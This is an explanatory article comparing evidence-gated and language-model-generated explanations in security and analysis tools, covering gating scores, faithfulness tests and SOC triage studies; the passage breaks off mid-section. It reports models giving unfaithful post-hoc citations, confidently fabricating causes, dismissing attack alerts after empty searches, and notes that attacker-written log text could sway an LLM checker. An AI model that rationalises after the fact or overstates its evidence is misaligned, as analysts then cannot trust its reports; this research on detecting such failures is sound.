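# Evidence-gated and generated explanations in AI tools for analysts

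## What is the difference between an evidence-gated and a generated explanation?

AI tools now give verdicts, such as "malicious" or "not malicious", on many of the cases that analysts handle, including security alerts, suspected fraud, doubtful claims and long documents. Many tools also give a written reason for the verdict. An evidence-gated tool displays a reason only if the records needed to support it are present. A generative tool has a language model write a reason for every case, whatever the records contain.

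A scanner might flag a software library on a server because the installed version is publicly listed as having a security flaw. An attacker could use the flaw to take over a machine that runs the library's code, but no data show whether any program on this server does. A generative tool still produces a confident paragraph on what the flaw allows, how much danger the server is in and why the analyst should patch it tonight. An evidence-gated tool shows the flag, says that data on what the server runs are missing, and gives no advice. The generated paragraph may be right, but the analyst has no data with which to check its central claim.

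### The analyst's work

An analyst's job is to judge incomplete records. The term here includes security, intelligence and fraud analysts, and fact-checkers. *Human centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, on the UK government's website, compares the intelligence analyst to a detective who links fingerprints and DNA with patterns of behaviour and is sometimes wrong.

In a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts, the flagged server is one item in a long queue. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One security chief described millions of logs a day. An engineer said some customers had bought security products that did not work together, or had never deployed them, so the records for a case were incomplete before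 any AI processed them. A manager recalled a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers in the early morning look like data theft without knowledge of the backup schedule.

Most of the interviewees wanted language models to err towards false alarms, because an analyst can review and discard a false alarm, while a missed attack may leave an intruder in the network. But a false alarm can stop the business if a tool or a person responds by cutting off a critical server. Analysts also have to answer for their conclusions. The same security chief asked how a customer would react on learning that ransomware had encrypted its systems because a language model made a mistake. These are the perceptions of volunteers interested in language models, so they are better evidence of what the job demands than of what the models can do.

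Baber points out in *Why AI systems need to explain themselves* that the system has far more data, but the human usually knows more about the wider situation. For instance, the analyst may know that the flagged server goes out of service on Friday.

### Two ends of a range

An evidence gate is a rule that shows, limits or withholds an explanation according to the evidence available for it, and an evidence-gated explanation is one that has passed such a rule. A generated explanation is free text that a language model writes to justify or interpret a verdict. In a gated tool, a rule outside the model determines whether advice appears at all. A good language model may well write "there are no runtime data, so the risk is unknown", but in a purely generative tool any such caution depends on how the model happens to word its answer.

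One product can therefore use both. Stella Ops' *Evidence‑Gated AI Explanations* (2025), a design note from a developer of vulnerability-scanning software, lists the kinds of evidence needed for a verdict on a flaw, including reachability (whether anything can call the vulnerable code), runtime data from the machine, and the supplier's statement on whether its product is affected (a VEX statement). The tool gives the available evidence a weighted score. If the score is too low, the tool hides its AI suggestions and shows the analyst this message: "We're missing runtime or VEX evidence. Add one source to unlock tailored remediation." With more evidence, it collapses the advice under a caution label. With enough, it displays text from a language model that gives repair steps with a citation for each, explains why the repair is safe, says what to do instead if the supplier declares the product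 unaffected, and provides a plan for undoing the change. The note reports no trial with users, and its closing offer to draft the interface components suggests that a chatbot wrote at least part of it. It is useful only as a clear specification of a gate.

Stella Ops' *Explainability Layer for Vulnerability Verdicts* (2025) describes a different mixture, in which fixed rules produce the verdict, each rule records a step that points to a piece of evidence, and a language model may add notes that carry no authority. Stella Ops' draft specification, *Reachability Lattice & Scoring Model*, gives the verdict an explicit "Unknown" state for incomplete data, which would apply to the flagged server. A designer can therefore gate the verdict, the reason or the advice separately. An analyst who pastes an alert into a general chatbot gets a fully generated explanation.

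### Three questions inside one word

"Explain this verdict" can mean at least three things: explain why the verdict is true, what made the model give it, or what the analyst should do now. For the server, whether "dangerous" is true depends on whether the vulnerable code runs and whether an attacker can reach it. The model may have given that verdict only because a version number matched. The analyst could patch, wait, or switch on a runtime sensor for a day and look again. The confident paragraph mixes these explanations, and a reader can easily mistake one for another.

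*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's error formally. Let X be the records on a case, f(X) the true answer and g(X) the model's answer. The error z(X) is 1 if f(X) ≠ g(X), and 0 otherwise. On the server, f(X) is whether an attacker could really exploit the library and g(X) is the tool's verdict. Developers derive most machine explanations from g, for example by listing the features that weighed most in the model's answer. Chen and colleagues argue formally that such an explanation can teach a person about g, but can improve their understanding of f or z only if they bring relevant knowledge of the task. An analyst who reads that the version number weighed most in the verdict learns something about the danger only if they already know that an old version number is weak evidence of danger. A runtime record comes from the server rather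 than from g, so it bears on f directly, although the analyst still has to know how to read it.

Advice requires still more material. *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis* (Baber, McCormick and Apperley) separates the "belief" in an explanation, which gives a reason why a pattern occurs, from the "policy", which justifies the belief and relates it to action. *Analytical Search* (Tu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates questions about what someone should do from questions about what happened or will happen, because a recommendation also requires explicit objectives and constraints. For example, proof that the library runs would not settle whether to patch tonight, because that depends on what the server does at night.

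### Grounded, faithful, right

Grounding is the link between a statement in an explanation and a record that the analyst can inspect. The link is strong if the record entails the statement, meaning that the statement must be true if the record is true. For example, an inventory entry with the version number entails "this version is installed" but not "this server is in danger", even if the explanation cites the entry for both.

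An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the model's verdict. In the server case, suppose a new runtime record shows that the company's web service loads the library. The tool's verdict is "dangerous", its explanation cites the record, and every sentence in the explanation is accurate. But the tool gave the same verdict before the record existed, because the library's name appears so often near reports of attacks in its training data. The explanation is therefore grounded but unfaithful. A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong verdict. Suppose the tool flagged the library because its version number is on the list, and the explanation gives that as the cause. The server was nevertheless safe, because the operating system's supplier had repaired the flaw without changing the version number, a common practice called backporting.

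The unfaithful explanation is good enough for an analyst who only wants to know about this server, since the record supports the verdict anyway. But a tool that reacts to the library's name will also flag the next server, whether or not the code runs there, and the analyst could not have predicted that from the earlier explanation.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents supplied by a search step. They call a citation faithful if the document was among those supplied, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This definition is narrower than the sense above, because an unsupported citation can never count as faithful. They use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model already has the answer from training and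 then attaches a document that fits. To look for this, they took a few words from an answer by Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, added them to a relevant document that the model had not cited, and asked again. Of the new answers that repeated the original statement, 57% cited the altered document.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a model with 7 billion parameters and worked out how often it would have cited the same document without the planted words. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article on him. When they copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. Across their data, this happened less often than in the earlier study. The rates were 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on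 three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 2.9% on a set built from web pages. The studies differ in the model, how they chose the planted words and how they counted hits, so the lower figures do not show that citations have become more faithful since 2024.

A reader cannot detect any of this from a single output. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) observe in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that the text can be identical whether the model drew on the document or on its memory. They swapped internal activations between runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with a relevant and an irrelevant document, and found that whether the model added a citation depended heavily on names in the question matching names in the document. They conclude that only examining the model's internals can establish faithfulness, but external tests can still catch a false account. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake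 and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY test the factors an explanation names for necessity, by changing a factor and seeing whether the output changes, and for sufficiency, by keeping it, removing the other changeable information and seeing whether the output stays the same. On the server, an engineer could delete the runtime record and rerun the tool. If the verdict stayed the same, it did not depend on that record, even if the explanation cites it. The citation experiments used short factual questions, and two of the three used small models, so they show that the failure occurs but are weak evidence of how often it occurs in current security tools.

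An explanation that passes an evidence gate can still be unfaithful. The gate checks that certain records exist, and those records bear on whether the verdict is true. The displayed steps show how the verdict was produced only if the rules that read the records also produce the verdict, as in the Stella Ops design with fixed rules. An explanation that a language model writes after the verdict is weaker evidence of how the verdict was produced. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that a model that correctly predicts a human choice and gives a plausible rationale may only be making a prediction and then composing a story to go with it. The same caution seems right for a model that explains a tool's verdict.

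### Trust and reliance

Trusting a tool is different from relying on it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, namely accepting or rejecting the tool's output. Trust affects reliance, but so do other factors. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among them, so an analyst at the end of a shift may accept output from a tool they distrust.

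| | Analyst accepts the output | Analyst rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting the tool's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, which requires the person to tell them apart. A plain rate of agreement does not measure this ability. If a tool is right in 95 cases of 100, an analyst who accepts everything scores 95% without distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones.

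The table can be used only when the right answer is known. Experimenters know it because they choose the cases, but the analyst with the flagged server does not know which row applies until someone finds out whether the library runs. The table also scores only verdicts, not the reasons for them. If the library does run, but in a different program from the one the generated paragraph names, an analyst who accepts "dangerous" is counted in the top left cell and may then patch the wrong program. And when a gated tool gives no advice, the analyst has nothing to accept or reject, so any harm from the lack of advice has to be measured another way.

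### What the two sides want

People who favour gating worry that an explanation can persuade without evidence to support it. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that language models can give sound reasoning even when they are wrong, and an analyst in the same study warned that source citations are not always reliable. A manager described how, when the tool works, someone skips a review, then skips it again, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A tool that withholds any claim about the server's danger until runtime data exist cannot persuade anyone of that danger before then, and it also shows the analyst what data to fetch.

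Generated explanations are appealing because an analyst with hundreds of alerts wants something usable on each, and often does not understand the record. One practitioner in the interviews could not read a log from a wireless controller, so he gave it to a language model with the device's documentation, and he valued the help he got. Generated text can also be accurate. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), a language model scored how well descriptions of the real attacks entailed the generated explanations, and the scores ranged from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5. But those scores cover only activity that the models had correctly identified as an attack, which is the easy half of the problem, and the judge had the true description to compare against. An analyst has no such description and does not know beforehand which activity was correctly identified.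 Many of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed still asked for reasoning and sources so that they could check a verdict.

Neither type of explanation has a settled practice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, finds little consensus on how tools should present sources alongside their output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that research on written explanations has mostly focused on making them fluent and asking users to rate them.

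Much of what a generative tool would write about the server is true whether or not the library runs, including what the flaw allows, how attackers use it, and which version fixes it. A strict gate removes this information along with the unsupported claim about this machine, which supporters of generation can fairly call wasteful. Supporters of gating can reply that a hurried reader will not separate the two, and will take a general description of a dangerous flaw as a finding that this server is vulnerable. Which side is right depends on how analysts read such paragraphs when they have a long queue.

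## How does a tool decide that it has enough evidence to explain?

The gate described in the Stella Ops design note of December 2025 checks which of the required kinds of evidence are present in each case, adds up their weights and compares the total with two cut-offs.

### Scoring the flagged server

The note gives weights to six kinds of evidence: reachability 0.22, runtime data 0.20, the supplier's statement 0.18, exploit signals (reports that attackers use the flaw) 0.15, proof of a patch or backport 0.15, and provenance (a signed record of where the software came from) 0.10. Each kind is either present (x = 1) or absent (x = 0), and the evidence coverage is

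coverage = 100 × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆)

The weights add up to 1, so coverage runs from 0 to 100. The tool hides its advice below 60, collapses it from 60 to 79 and shows it by default from 80. On the flagged server, the arithmetic works out like this:

| Records present | Coverage | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit signals, provenance | 25 | Hidden |
| Exploit signals, provenance, reachability | 47 | Hidden |
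| Exploit signals, provenance, reachability, runtime data | 67 | Collapsed |
| Exploit signals, provenance, reachability, runtime data, supplier's statement | 85 | Shown |
| Everything except runtime data | 80 | Shown |
| All six | 100 | Shown, with a "High confidence" ribbon |

The note's sample case scores 67, or 47 without its runtime data. The flagged server also scores 47 if a call graph (a map of which code can call which) shows that some program could reach the vulnerable code but nobody has observed whether any program does. If the analyst then switches on a runtime sensor for a day, the advice appears in collapsed form. A statement from the supplier expands it fully.

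The total score does not show which record is missing. A case can reach 80 with only one kind of evidence missing, which can be any kind except reachability. So the tool can show advice by default on a server where nobody has checked whether the library runs, which was the problem with the flagged server. At 85, the missing record is proof of a patch or backport. If the operating system's supplier has already backported a fix, the tool will recommend one that the server does not need. A designer could avoid both results by requiring certain records for certain statements, for example by allowing no claim about danger without runtime data, however high the total.

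The note is an untested proposal and doesn't justify its weights or cut-offs. It lists eight kinds of evidence but gives weights to only six, and its sample caution message uses a total of five ("3/5 evidence buckets"). The numbers look like placeholders, and a team that adopted the scheme would have to work out its own weights and cut-offs.

### Presence is not support

The supplier's statement adds 18 points whichever of the note's three answers the supplier gives: affected, not affected or under investigation. The server's score therefore rises from 67 to 85, and repair advice appears by default, even if the supplier says the product is not affected.

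"Not affected" can also be the basis for an explanation of why the analyst can leave the server alone, and the generated text has to cover that case too. The note gives counterevidence its own tab, but the language model still has to handle the contradiction or the analyst has to notice it. Coverage measures how much of the checklist the tool has filled in, so six records that contradict each other would still receive the "High confidence" ribbon.

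The zeros are also ambiguous. Runtime data may be absent because nobody switched on the sensor, because the sensor ran and recorded nothing, or because the query failed. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that language models handle the second case badly. They gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded logs that contained a multi-stage attack. The model could search the surrounding logs and had to either escalate each alert to an analyst or dismiss it. They tested five common ways of organising its work, from a single pass to repeated self-checking. With ReAct, in which each search result guides the next search, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing and 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. In four of the five set-ups, it dismissed at least 88%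 of attack alerts after empty searches.

An empty search may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Some attacks may also leave fewer traces, making them harder to recognise, so the empty results may not have caused all of these dismissals. Even so, a gate that records only "present" or "absent" cannot distinguish a careful search that found nothing from no search at all.

### Where to put the cut-off

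Suppose an explanation is sound with probability p, where "sound" means that the evidence really supports it. Showing a sound explanation gains b, showing an unsound one costs c, and showing nothing is worth 0. The tool should then show the explanation when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

p × b > (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to p > c / (b + c)

If an unsound explanation does four times as much harm as a sound one does good (b = 1, c = 4), the cut-off is 0.8. It is 0.5 if harm and benefit are equal, and 0.95 if the harm is 19 times the benefit.

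p is a probability and coverage is a share of a checklist, so this does not by itself justify the note's cut-off at 80. To connect the two, a team could have experts judge whether a few hundred old explanations were sound, then calculate the share that were sound at each level of coverage. If only 70% were sound at a coverage of 80, the cut-off would be too low for these costs.

If collapsing the panel only makes analysts open the advice less often, benefit and harm shrink in proportion and the formula still gives a cut-off of 0.8. A lower cut-off for collapsed advice makes sense only if the caution label reduces harm proportionally more than benefit, for example because people who open the panel check the citations. With b still at 1, c would have to fall from 4 to 1.5 to justify a cut-off of 0.6. Valuing silence at 0 is also a simplification, because hiding advice does some harm. If that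 harm is w, the condition becomes p > (c − w) / (b + c), and the tool should explain more often.

A cut-off trades the number of explanations against their quality. This can be shown on a graph with the share of cases explained on the horizontal axis and the share of shown explanations that are unsound on the vertical axis. Suppose that 30 in every 100 explanations would be unsound. A tool that shows them all is at the far right of the graph, at a height of 30%. Raising the cut-off moves it left and, if the score is any good, down. The tool might then show 60 explanations with 6 unsound (10%) or, at a still higher cut-off, 30 with 1 unsound (about 3%). With b = 1 and c = 4, showing all 100 is worth 70 − 120 = −50, showing 60 is worth 54 − 24 = 30, and showing 30 is worth 29 − 4 = 25. In this invented example, the setting with the lowest error rate is therefore not the best one. If the score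 had nothing to do with soundness, the line would be flat, and a higher cut-off would lose explanations without improving the rest.

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* that a model's confidence in its verdict, which most models already supply, can work badly as a score for deciding whether to explain. They studied explanations that list how much each feature of a case contributed to the verdict. Their tool, REX, gives each explanation a quality score φ and withholds both the verdict and the explanation if φ is below a threshold τ. A small classifier computes φ from the explanation itself and from measurements of its faithfulness and its stability (whether the same verdict could get a conflicting explanation). The classifier learns from explanations labeled good or bad.

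The researchers judged each score by its chance of ranking a random good explanation above a random bad one; guessing gives 0.5. REX reached between 0.67 and 0.99 on five datasets. The model's confidence reached only 0.24 on a dataset about telling sleep from waking, where more confident verdicts tended to come with worse explanations. This fits the problem of shortcuts, where a model gives accurate and confident verdicts for the wrong reasons.

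The evidence that REX outperforms its rivals is less convincing than the evidence that confidence fails. The researchers simulated the human judgements on these five datasets, counting an explanation as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible. REX took two of those three properties as inputs, which gave it an advantage. The researchers later collected 1,050 explanations with five human annotations each, and they report that REX also outperformed its rivals on these real judgements.

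They offer two ways to set the threshold τ. A team can reject the same share of cases as had bad explanations in the training data, or reject only as many as people have time to decide themselves. The second is practical, but on a busy night in a SOC the team would have to lower the threshold, and analysts would see weaker explanations just when they had the least time to check them.

### Checking the records before writing

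A more flexible gate would check whether the particular records can answer the particular question, instead of applying a fixed checklist to every case. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines such a test for RAG systems. A context, meaning the retrieved documents, is sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it, and insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. A supplier's statement that contradicts the other records could therefore lower the result of this test, whereas it can only raise the coverage score.

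In one published example, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context is that he lives in Paris. That is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

The test's main practical advantage is that it doesn't require a proposed answer, so a tool can run it before a language model writes anything. But a sufficient context can contain a wrong answer. If an out-of-date inventory lists version 2.1 of the library and the server has version 2.4, the inventory is still sufficient for the question "which version is installed?".

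Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the context was insufficient. Sometimes the documents supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. A tool that stayed silent whenever the context was insufficient would discard all those correct answers. The researchers therefore used a small separate model that combined the sufficiency rating with the answering model's confidence to decide whether to let the answer through. Among the answers it let through, the share of correct ones rose by 2–10%.

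That trade-off seems worse for an analyst than for someone who wants a fact from Wikipedia. An answer that the model partly remembers may well be right, but the case file contains nothing to check it against. Such an answer gets full marks on the benchmarks, but an analyst who later has to justify the decision to a customer cannot use it.

### Checking the sentences after writing

Other gates test the text after the model writes it. They usually split it into sentences and check whether the cited record entails each one. In the paragraph on the flagged server, no record entails the claim that the server is in danger, so the gate deletes or marks that sentence. It keeps the general description of the flaw because a public advisory entails it. A paragraph can still mislead as a whole even if every sentence passes.

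The check has to consider records together. Suppose one record shows that the web service loads the library and another shows that the service accepts connections from the internet. The two records together support the sentence "Internet traffic can reach a program that loads the library", but neither does alone. A gate that tests each citation separately would delete that sentence, even though it is correct and probably the most useful one in the paragraph.

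*AWARE-RG* (Bashir, Podder and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate of this kind, built for analysts who protect industrial plants. It models the flare system of a gas plant in Algeria with 90 facts and 48 possible actions. An analyst describes an attack and asks why it would or would not put out the flare. A planning program tests the attack step by step and keeps a trace of which conditions hold. A small language model turns the trace into an explanation, and a last step removes any claim that the trace does not support. In one example, the analyst described an attack that went straight from a Windows server to an industrial controller. The program found that the attacker would first need access to a particular network port on the controller, and the explanation recommended blocking that port.

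Over 100 questions, Bashir and colleagues report an unsupported-claim rate of 3% overall and 8% for one group of questions from analysts on the operational side, although they write that the last step eliminates invented content. These rates are still low, but the planning program had done the hard reasoning before the language model wrote anything, and the test took place on one modelled plant. A typical SOC has no complete model of its network to check sentences against.

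Entailment does not test faithfulness. One way to test it is to check whether the cited reasons alone still trigger the alarm. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SGDB*, applied this test to a system that inspects photographs of products such as bags of screws. The system measures the objects in a photograph and checks them against a set of rules, for example on the number of bolts or the length of a screw. Each rule contributes a number z, which grows with the deviation. The alarm score is the largest z plus one hundredth of the sum of all the z values, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. To explain an alarm, the system adds rules to the explanation in descending order of z until their score alone exceeds the threshold.

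Across 5,725 alarms, the explanation needed an average of 1.006 of the roughly seven rules the system had run. Citing only the top rule would have left the explanation incomplete in 17 cases, all involving photographs of tape. In one of these, three rules each contributed 4.044522. Two of them together scored 4.125413, exactly the threshold, and the alarm went off only when the third was added. One of the three recorded only that a measurement was missing, so a lack of evidence was part of the reason for the alarm.

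The chosen rules passed the test on all 5,725 alarms, but this was almost guaranteed because the program keeps adding rules until they pass. The informative result is how few rules it needed. The test also doesn't measure whether an alarm is correct. On the larger of its two image collections, the system raised an alarm on 11.36% of the normal images, and the explanations of those false alarms passed the test too. The system also misread an image of a faulty tray of cookies and reported nine checks with no deviations.

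The test is exact only because fixed rules produce the verdict, so a program can set the other rules to zero and recompute the score. When a language model produces the verdict, the nearest equivalent is to rerun the model on an edited input, as Pawar and colleagues did.

### A higher standard for closing an alert

None of these gates depends on whether the verdict would close the alert or escalate it. In a SOC, a missed attack is worse than a false alarm, partly because nobody may look at a closed alert again. By the formula above, closing an alert should require a much higher p than escalating it.

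Tsegai and colleagues built this asymmetry into a system called AIDA. A language model called the "Strategist" chooses searches and gives a verdict with cited evidence. An ordinary program runs the searches and logs whether each one found records, found nothing or failed. A second model, the "Adversary", checks the verdict and evidence for contradictions and gaps, but isn't given the Strategist's reasoning. A third, the "Judge", makes the decision or orders another round of searches. The Judge may escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of malicious activity. It may close one only with positive evidence that the activity is harmless, or after an investigation complete enough to justify closing.

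In the test with 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to the attack. The best of the five ordinary set-ups missed 91 of these (40.4%), while AIDA missed 7 (3.1%). AIDA sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the others, but this is hardly excessive when 18.0% of the alerts belonged to the attack. It correctly closed about 1,010 harmless alerts, or about 144 for each attack alert it missed. Its closures were therefore worthwhile if the harm from one missed attack alert is less than about 144 times the benefit of one correct closure.

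The experiments do not cleanly separate the effect of the stricter rule for closing from the rest of the improvement. The researchers ran parts of AIDA alone on 300 of the alerts, including 54 from the attack. The Strategist without the Adversary or Judge caught 50 of the 54, as did the complete system. In the full test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time cancelling a mistaken escalation. It never reversed a Strategist verdict that would have dismissed an attack, and it never ordered a second round of searches when the system ran on GPT-4.1. The debate between the models therefore reduced false alarms, but the large fall in missed attacks had already happened by the time the Strategist gave its verdict.

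The rule may still have caused the improvement, because the researchers wrote it into the instructions of all three models. They told the Strategist to treat dismissal as the decision with higher stakes and not to take an empty search as a sign that an alert is harmless. Consistent with these instructions, it made an average of 4.79 searches before a dismissal and 2.27 before an escalation. But the Strategist also differed from the ordinary set-ups in other ways. It received tidier search results, and the researchers had calibrated its instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. It was also advised that for scanning and reconnaissance, the alert's own content may be the only available signal, and directory and WordPress scanning made up 220 of the 225 attack alerts. Isolating the rule's effect would require rerunning the test with only the sentences about dismissal deleted,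 and the published comparisons do not include such a test.

The test data are another reason for caution. According to the paper's breakdown, 220 of the attack alerts came from two detection rules for web-server errors, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either. A single line of code that escalated every such error would have missed 5 attack alerts, compared with AIDA's 7, and raised no false alarms. Nobody could have known this in advance, and on a real network such errors are often harmless. Still, the fall from 40.4% to 3.1% mainly shows that the ordinary set-ups failed at something easy. A second recording had more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 95% of the attack alerts there, which is more encouraging, although only about 20 of the recording's 337 alerts were attacks.

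### When the checker is a language model

The Stella Ops scheme calculates its score without a language model, so the same records always give the same score. Most of the stricter gates depend on interpreting text. If a language model does that, its mistakes carry over into the gate's decisions.

Even a coverage gate may need a person or model to read the documents and sort them by type. If a model mistakenly files a supplier's statement about a different version of the library as evidence about this server, the score rises by 18 points and no later step corrects the error.

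Even an accurate sufficiency check can let through many bad cases if most cases lack enough evidence. Joren and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, as a sufficiency rater on 115 questions with deliberately difficult contexts. It was right 93% of the time. Their figures imply that it wrongly passed about 4 of the 53 insufficient contexts and wrongly rejected about 4 of the 62 sufficient ones. If the same error rates held in a SOC where 900 of 1,000 cases lacked enough evidence, the rater would pass about 94 of the 100 good cases and about 68 of the 900 bad ones. Roughly four in ten of the explanations shown to analysts would then rest on insufficient evidence, and that share would rise if insufficient cases were even more common.

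Models trained specifically for entailment can instead reject contexts that are sufficient. Joren and colleagues tried one that was right about 94% of the contexts it passed but recognised only 73% of the sufficient ones, partly because entailment is a stricter condition than sufficiency. A tool that relied on such a model would often withhold explanations it had enough evidence to give.

Letting a model check its own work can be worse than no check. In two of the five set-ups that Tsegai and colleagues tested, the model reviewed its verdict before submitting it. In the first, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong. In the second, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Most of the changes in the first set-up came without any new record, so the model had reinterpreted what it already had. This is the main argument for giving the check to a separate model without access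 to the first one's reasoning, as AIDA does.

Separating the models' roles does not help when they all use the same incomplete records. The one attack alert that AIDA missed on the second recording was part of a scan that requested many web addresses in turn. The Strategist searched for the single address in the alert and found only that alert. The Strategist, Adversary and Judge then all approved closing the alert. The Adversary could criticise the evidence but could not run its own search, so the extra approvals added no protection.

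How strictly a written rule is applied also depends on the model. The researchers gave AIDA's instructions, including the rule against closing an alert without good evidence, to five other models and tested them on the sample with 54 attack alerts. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1 and caught 93% of the attacks. Gemma4 31B caught all of them but raised many false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B caught 9%. In the Stella Ops scheme, by contrast, replacing the language model would change the advice but not the conditions for showing it.

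A mistake can also enter before the evidence gate. In an attack on their own system, Bashir and colleagues phrased a step about the industrial controller so vaguely that the language model translated it into a step about the Windows server. The translation passed every formal check because the action existed and its parts fitted together. The program would then have produced a well-supported explanation of the wrong attack, along with matching advice. A human expert caught the error. The researchers require such a review for every question, which is a heavy demand on the experts whose time the tool is meant to save.

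Ji and colleagues use an ordinary program, rather than the language model, to check the explanation. The model receives the chosen rules without any numbers and writes a sentence for each, and the program then adds the measurements. The program rejects the text if the text contradicts the recorded decision, leaves out a rule, cites a record that is not on the list or fails to mention missing evidence. The user then gets the plain record of the rules instead. This check is predictable and takes little computation, but none of the listed conditions compares the meaning of a sentence with its record. A sentence that called an overlong screw too short could pass if it carried the right label. A language model might notice the mistake, but it would also make errors of its own.

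Security tools face an added difficulty because some of their evidence comes from the attacker, who chooses the web addresses, file names and program identifiers that end up in the logs. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that AIDA may decide wrongly when an adversary has influenced the evidence. If a language model reads such a log to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, the log may contain text that the intruder wrote to influence its output. A program that only counts records is not affected by such text, but an intruder who can forge a record can still raise the count.

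## What do language models write when the evidence is thin?

The question "why is this server in danger?" assumes that the server is in danger. The file on the flagged server has no runtime data, so a careful answer would start by questioning that assumption. Language models often name a cause without questioning it.

### Why a model supplies a cause

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured how much a question's wording affects a model's answer. They gave several models about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, each worded in five increasingly forceful ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an evidence-based article supporting the claim. Even with step-by-step reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims on average, and 37–70% at the most forceful wording.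 The average was about 32% for GPT-5 Mini and about 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For claims with mixed evidence, which are closer to an analyst's problem, the researchers counted only a neutral response as correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one in 3.9% of cases and GPT-5 Mini in 17.5%. With reasoning on, four of the six models gave neutral responses to these claims less often, although all six became better at rejecting false claims.

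Training probably adds to the problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame how developers grade models. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability p therefore scores p points on average, which is never less than the score for "I don't know". This grading amounts to setting the penalty c for a wrong answer to 0 in the formula for the gate's cut-off. The cut-off is then 0, and the best strategy is to answer every question.

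Human preferences have a similar effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people whose ratings developers use in training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. Both works are mainly about factual answers. Applying their findings to explanations of causes is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because "the records don't show why" looks much like "I don't know" to a grader.

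A model also needs a source for the cause it gives. Kalai and colleagues show that a model will make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, even if its training text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The reason for last night's alert on one company's server does not appear in the training text at all. The text does contain a lot about what usually causes such alerts, but it is probably skewed, because people write up night-time transfers that turned out to be theft and rarely those that turned out to be backups.

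### An audit of 14,922 explanations

In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models commit epistemic overreach, which they define as giving an explanation that implies more than the available evidence can justify. Such an explanation can still be true. For example, a student may well have moved less on Tuesday because she was stressed, but a step count cannot establish that.

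The study used sensor records and mood reports from US college students in three existing datasets (StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience). It covered 829 days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood fell at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. The task resembles explaining an alert, where a program has detected a departure from a baseline and someone wants to know why, but the records are incomplete. One standard deviation is a low threshold, though. If a student's days followed a normal distribution, about one in six would meet it, so perhaps nothing in particular happened on many of these days.

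For each day, the model received the student's baseline and three days of records, at one of three nested levels of evidence:

- Level 1 held activity, sleep and any mood reports.
- Level 2 added signs of interaction, such as calls, conversations and phone use.
- Level 3 added context. In StudentLife this was the student's calendar, classes and deadlines, and in the other two datasets it was location and the university's academic calendar.

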